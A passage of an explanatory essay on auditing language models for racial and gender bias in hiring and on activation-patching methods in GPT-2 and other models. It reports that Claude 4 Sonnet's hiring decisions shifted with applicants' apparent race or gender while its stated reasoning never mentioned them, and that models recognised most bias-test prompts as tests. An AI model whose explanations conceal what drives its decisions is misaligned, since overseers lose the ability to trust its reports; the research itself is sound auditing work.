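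Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated one application at a time, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applicants. The three fields, four demographic groups and three formats gave 36 comparisons. About two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and after a correction for this, none was significant. The estimated racial gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 points, and its margin of error excluded gaps larger than half a point in either direction.

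Their hiring ratings slightly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.047 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same direction that Gao and colleagues report. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The researchers suspect that post-training causes this, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, but the name test can't confirm it.

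Other results point the opposite way for some groups. An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), tested several models on about 361,000 invented résumés. According to their summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. The models included GPT-4o as well as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the age of the models may not fully explain the disagreement. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) found that résumés with White or male names did better in up to 85.1% of cases. That study used models to measure how similar a résumé was to a job description, rather than to answer questions. The 85.1% counts how often one name did better, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent difference in similarity could produce it.

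### What the rest of the prompt changes

Let c stand for everything in the prompt except the name and the résumé, such as the instructions, the company and the form of the answer. With one template, an audit estimates

Δ(c) = average over résumés r of [f(Black-sounding name, r, c) − f(White-sounding name, r, c)]

for a single value of c. A clear gap proves that the name can affect this model's decisions. Finding no gap, however precisely, shows only that there is none on average with this template. Averaging over many templates gives a broader result, but like any partial dependence it depends on which ones go into the average.

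Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how much c can matter. They gave models real résumés from information technology with altered names, and told them in every prompt not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, there was almost no gap. Then they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Using the details of the technology company Meta, they got these results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude:

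| Prompt | Racial gap in interview rates |
| --- | --- |
| Simple, yes or no | close to 0 |
| With company details, yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With company details, reasoning before the answer | not measurable |
| The same, accepting only the top 10% of candidates | the gap returns |

(In the last row, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

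Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's statements about diversity, which suggests that those statements didn't cause it.

The models' written reasons didn't reveal the effect either. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either one.

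A gap in yes-or-no answers can also grow even if a model responds no more strongly to a name. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and a certain name adds 1 point. If the cut-off is 20 and 1% of the résumés are within a point below it, the name raises the acceptance rate by 1 percentage point. If a stricter instruction moves the cut-off to 70, where 8% of the résumés are within a point below it, the same name raises the rate by 8 percentage points. This might be part of what happened when Karvonen and Marks asked for the top 10%, but they didn't test it.

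It is also unclear whether current models still respond to company details in this way. Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models but kept their prompts minimal, so their results don't rule out that they do.

The measured bias also depends on how the question is asked. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models that had to choose between two equally qualified candidates favoured the one with a female name across 70 professions, but the difference was negligible when they rated each résumé alone. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a clear majority. When neutral labels replaced the names, several models slightly favoured "Candidate A".

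Vohra and Ravikiran allowed models to rank applications as tied. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time, but they did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. So showing applications that are otherwise identical side by side gives no information about a preference.

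For their main ranking test, Vohra and Ravikiran therefore gave the four applicants different qualifications and rotated the names, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of qualification and in each position on the list. As in the experiment with employers, the comparison depends on balance across many cases rather than on a matched pair. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect roughly equal to or larger than the largest demographic effect on the rankings.

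A subset of the applications can lose this balance. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for one subset, Black-sounding names seemed to do worse by 0.32, but those names happened to be on weaker applications there. When the two wordings were compared on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01.

Gao and Kreiss, by contrast, found large effects of wording in a different task. They asked six models to complete sentences about people with physical attributes such as long hair, and counted "he", "she" and "they". Mentioning gender or phrasing the task as an instruction typically moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another, mostly away from "he" and towards "they". Some shift is unsurprising when one prompt asks for a "word" and the other for a "gendered pronoun", but small changes to prompts from earlier studies also often shifted or reversed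 the measured bias.

### What else a name signals

Changing only the name on a résumé keeps the rest of the page fixed, but it can also change several things the employer infers about the applicant, because a name can suggest class, age, religion or country of origin as well as race. Suppose an employer's rating falls by 2 points if they think an applicant is Black and by 1 point if they think the applicant is poor. If a name raises the perceived probability that the applicant is Black by 0.9 and that the applicant is poor by 0.4, the rating falls by 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 points. A name that signals race just as strongly but doesn't signal poverty lowers the rating by 1.8 points.

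To check how people perceived the names, Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each one, and whether it sounded White, African-American or something else. Most names gave the intended impression, but they dropped a few, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were distinctively African-American in the birth records but that many people didn't recognise as such.

They also tested whether employers were reacting to social class. Names whose bearers had more educated mothers didn't get noticeably more callbacks. If Black-sounding names had signalled poverty, an address in a wealthier neighbourhood should have helped those applicants more than others, but it didn't. This makes class a less likely explanation, though the mothers' education describes the people who chose the names, not what employers infer from them.

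The signal may also change over time. The babies in the birth records were in their twenties when Bertrand and Mullainathan sent the résumés, and are about 50 now. Gao and colleagues used some names from the same lists for applicants to entry-level jobs. Both applicants in a pair were the same age, but an old-fashioned name could still affect the answer.

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they used suggest class as well as race, that they can't separate the two, and that they didn't measure how well the models recognised the names. In India, names can also signal caste. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, but Rao and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect of caste, gender or region when they changed the names in interview transcripts.

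Other signals of race don't isolate it either. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. Models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, but a college may also suggest prestige or a field of study.

To check whether race explained the college gap, Karvonen and Marks altered the models internally. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they had found a pattern in these numbers that separated Black from White applicants in a different dataset. Setting that pattern to a neutral value greatly reduced the gap. This supports the idea that the models inferred race from the college, but doesn't prove it, because the pattern could include other things correlated with race, such as class.

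### Whether race or sex can change alone

Some critics think the problem goes beyond finding a cleaner signal. Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with a US court decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (Phenomenal World, 2019). The court's central question was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal.

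In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this model of discrimination is wrong because it treats race as something one could add to otherwise identical people. This differs from the familiar objection that nobody can change a person's race. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it, as "cruel" does. To identify discrimination from a difference between two callback rates, we also need an account of the social meanings and practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

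In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply a similar argument to sex. Researchers who use causal diagrams usually draw sex as a cause with arrows to its effects, such as career breaks, and assume that sex can be changed while those effects stay fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

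In chess, moving diagonally is part of what makes a piece a bishop, not an effect of being one, so we can't ask how good a bishop would be if it moved like a rook and was otherwise the same. Similarly, if expectations about who looks after children are part of what being a woman means in a society, holding all such expectations fixed leaves only a physical trait to change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that treating people badly because of a mere physical trait would be irrational or mean, but would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

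They suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a category and asking how its social meaning would change if some of those parts were different. This may clarify what is wrong with a practice, but it doesn't give an auditor a quantity to measure.

Defenders of the tests answer that the experiment doesn't have to change anyone's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change at the moment of the decision. Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a cluster of components and vary the components. Bertrand and Mullainathan write of racial differences for convenience, but note that, strictly speaking, their results concern how strongly a name suggests a race, and may not apply to African-Americans whose names don't suggest theirs.

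This reply seems right about what the experiment measures, since a name can change while the rest of the résumé stays the same. This is even clearer for a language model, which receives only the text. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that researchers commonly go on to equate the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment, and courts may then accept or reject claims on that basis.

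That step is especially risky when a test finds no effect. An employer who ignored names but rejected every graduate of Howard University would pass the test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work showing that résumés can reveal demographic identity even after identifying details are removed.

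Researchers can also test whether "perceived race" is a single thing for a language model. If it were, every signal of the same group should shift the answers in the same direction, differing only in strength. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared first names, explicit labels such as "Black male", dialect and earlier conversations in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Across 14.8 million prompts, they asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice where the user's race and gender should make no difference.

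For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much a signal changed the answer compared with no signal. With the same type of signal, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.98. Between different types of signal for the same group, the correlation was only 0.66, so the type of signal mattered more than the group. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. Part of this may come from features other than race, since writing a question in dialect also changes its grammar. If they had used only names, they would have found little or no average difference between Black and White users, whereas explicit labels and dialect often produced one.

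## An attention head in GPT-2: when the other parts respond

To test whether language models inferred race from a college's name, Karvonen and Marks changed numbers inside the models instead of words in the prompt. Researchers use the same operation to find out which parts of a network produce an answer. They replace the output of one part, keep the input the same, and see how the answer changes. When an analyst changes the area of a flat, the entry for rooms stays at two. But the later parts of a network calculate their outputs from the earlier ones, so those outputs change too unless the researcher freezes them.

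A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads do part of this work. Each head gives a weight to every token so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. The activation of a head or another component is the set of numbers it outputs for a particular text. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

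### The heads that copy a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They used sentences that break off before the last name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

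To see which heads matter, a researcher can proceed like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and save the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one head's activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the two logit differences.

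To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. These sentences have the same grammar as the original but no repeated name, so the replacement mostly removes the information about which name comes next. Setting the activation to zero would be simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output.

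Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference most (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0). On average, they put 59% of their weight on the indirect object, and they copy whichever name they put weight on. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the name's score instead. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice and shift the name movers' weight away from it. Wang and colleagues assigned a role in this task to 26 of the 144 heads.

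Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name to the output. They picked the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers.

### Direct and total effects

The drop of 5% is a total effect, since the later heads were free to respond. To get the direct effect, the researcher freezes every later component at its original output. If a is the original activation, a′ its replacement and m(a) the outputs of the later components, then

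direct effect = f(a′, m(a)) − f(a, m(a))

total effect = f(a′, m(a′)) − f(a, m(a))

The later components are mediators, as intensive care was between asthma and survival. Only the direct effect holds everything else fixed.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Head A adds 3 to the logit difference and head C adds 1. Head B comes after A and adds 0.7 × (3 − a), where a is what A adds, so B adds nothing when A works normally.

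| What we remove | A adds | B adds | C adds | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A, with B frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, with B recomputed | 0 | 2.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The direct effect of removing A is −3, but the total effect is only −0.9. Removing C lowers the logit difference by 1, so a ranking by total effect puts C above A, even though A contributes three times as much. B comes last because removing it alone changes nothing. The four-corner difference for A and B is 4 − 3.1 − 4 + 1 = −2.1, which is the loss that B makes up for when A is removed.

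We would use the loss of 0.9 to describe what happens when A fails, and A's direct contribution of 3 to explain how the intact model reaches its answer. But we would miss much of the circuit in GPT-2 if we measured only direct effects. A component can affect the logits directly only from the last position in the text, and the heads that detect the repeated name act earlier, at the second "John". Their direct effect is therefore zero, although the name movers depend on them.

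### How much of the loss a network repairs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. So dropout isn't necessary for this compensation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

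McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole layer with its output on other prompts and measured the effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because damage to one layer should also disturb the layers after it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, when they replaced the attention output of layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than before.

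They also found that some late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, which is −0.9 − (−3) = 2.1 for head A above. They measured it in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training text. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, so that there was something to repair. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing them still had a small effect.

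McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a network would withstand a kind of damage it never encounters in use. But networks in use can suffer similar damage from quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with very few digits. Quantized heads still work, but less precisely. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports compensation in a smaller Pythia model after some of its heads were quantized to 4 bits. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for head 9.9 increased as GPT-2 was trained further on indirect-object sentences. The paper suggests that the number of backup heads grew, but calls for further investigation.

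### Backup or released brake

When the name movers in GPT-2 are removed, part of the compensation comes from heads that suppress the name less, not from spare heads switching on, as the word "backup" suggests. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally lower the score of the name. Without the name movers there is less of a prediction to suppress, so these two heads suppress less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to them. If such a head usually subtracts 1.5 from the logit difference and now subtracts 0.5, the model regains 1 point.

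The proportions probably vary between models and with the amount of damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* separates this weaker suppression from the response of all the other components. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. The rest includes both the weaker suppression and an effect of the final normalization, which rescales the whole list of numbers before the model computes the logits.

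Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does have one. They argue that the later components already counteract the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal stops them from doing so.

Removing a head completely can't show whether another part responds gradually or switches on only when the head is nearly gone. In the invented example, B adds 2.1 − 0.7a at every value of a, so its contribution grows steadily as a falls. If B instead stayed at 0 until a fell below 1 and then jumped to 2.1, every number in the table would be the same. To tell the two apart, we need the whole curve between a = 3 and a = 0.

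Ahmad and colleagues measured such curves in four models that judged statements as true or false. They weakened and then reversed the signal that carried the verdict, measuring each later component's contribution at each step. Of 81 components, 68 responded in proportion to the signal; 52 of these worked against it and 16 worked with it. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven worked against the signal.

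This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for those components, but weaker evidence that a single explanation covers all self-repair. Three of the GPT-2 heads didn't fit, and Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components in the four larger models for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity. The lines also hold only for signal strengths that occur naturally, and the response levels off beyond that range.

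Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes the three name movers first, then scores each of the other 141 heads by how much its importance has grown. This method picked out the eight known backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.60 for removing heads one at a time from the intact model. However, it requires knowing which heads to remove first.

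### Removing a part and putting it back

So far the researcher has run the original sentence and inserted an activation from the altered one. The researcher can also run the altered sentence and insert an activation from the original to see whether the right answer comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first method "noising" and the second "denoising", and stress that the two aren't symmetric.

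Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B, and is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Under an AND rule, the score is 1 only if both components have their original activations, while under an OR rule one is enough.

| | AND | OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B both original | 1 | 1 |
| Only B original | 0 | 1 |
| Only A original | 0 | 1 |
| Neither original | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A (first row minus second) | 1 | 0 |
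| Effect of restoring A (third row minus fourth) | 0 | 1 |

Removing one component at a time identifies both components if the behavior needs both (AND), but neither if either one is enough (OR). Restoring one at a time identifies both under OR and neither under AND. Name movers and their backups are roughly an OR, which is why removing the name movers had so little effect. A head and the earlier head whose output it needs are closer to an AND. Removal tests whether a component is necessary while everything else works, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient while everything else is altered.

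The gap between the two effects is a four-corner difference, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove for a single component and everything that bypasses it:

effect of removing − effect of restoring = f(both original) − f(only A original) − f(only B original) + f(neither original)

It is +1 for AND, −1 for OR, and 0 if the later layers simply add up the two contributions.

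How much this matters depends on the second sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by both effects. When the second sentence only swapped the names, the two rankings correlated at 0.92. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The interaction tends to be larger when the replacement moves the activations further.

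Removal understates the backup heads because their interaction with the rest of the network is negative. Using only restoration doesn't solve the problem, because it gives scores near zero to the heads that detect the repeated name, whose signal is of little use unless other heads are working too. Scores for single heads also don't predict the effect of changing a group. Removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than removing only the 26 heads of the circuit did.

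### Activations the network never produces

Overwriting one activation combines numbers from two runs, perhaps in a way that no single run would produce. This is the problem of unrealistic rows again, inside the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and all natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin.

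To measure the departure in real language models, they compared the cloud of altered activations with the cloud of natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. For three common types of intervention, this distance was larger than the baseline they got by comparing natural activations with each other.

Such a departure is often harmless because it may not affect later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the output doesn't change.

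Changing some features while the others stay fixed does harm when it triggers a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that distinguishes two classes, A and B. One of its units outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0 for all four natural inputs, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

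A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first input of class B. The unit outputs 0.5 for the result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and this output alone changes the network's answer to A. The network recognises real inputs of class A with other units, which stay at 0 here. The experiment therefore gives the false impression that the network recognises class A by this difference.

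Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The intervention misleads someone who wants to describe how the network normally works, but this may not matter to someone who only wants to control the answer. Even control is risky, though, because an unnatural activation that does nothing in one context can change the answer in another.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues tested adding a penalty to distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the directions in the activations that carry a given variable. The penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural ones in which the variables have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a light penalty reduced the distance without making the interventions less accurate. On simulated data, the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions found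 also worked better on classes left out of the search. But the penalty applies to harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance identifies the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and designed the pathways so that none of the test sentences activated them. They then switched the pathways off to find out which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

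When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. The misleading successes were therefore closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can switch the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

Their own test instead limits each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their usual range, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Checking a penguin's measurements one at a time misses unnatural combinations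 in the same way. A version that compares whole patterns of activity did better in some of these cases but not all.

The risk is greatest when a program searches for an intervention that works, because it will use any pathway that gives the right answer. On the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search went mainly through the planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in the later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When Liu and Chen kept the search from using the genuine signal, the penalty made misleading successes on the pronoun task rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still went mainly through the planted pathways. They haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

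In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range, which is fairly reassuring. The exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on a verb-agreement task did. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, partly because of self-repair, in which later neurons may compensate for the ones being limited and distort the measurement. The 0.8% figure also doesn't cover unnatural combinations of normal values. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that relied on such combinations, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes.
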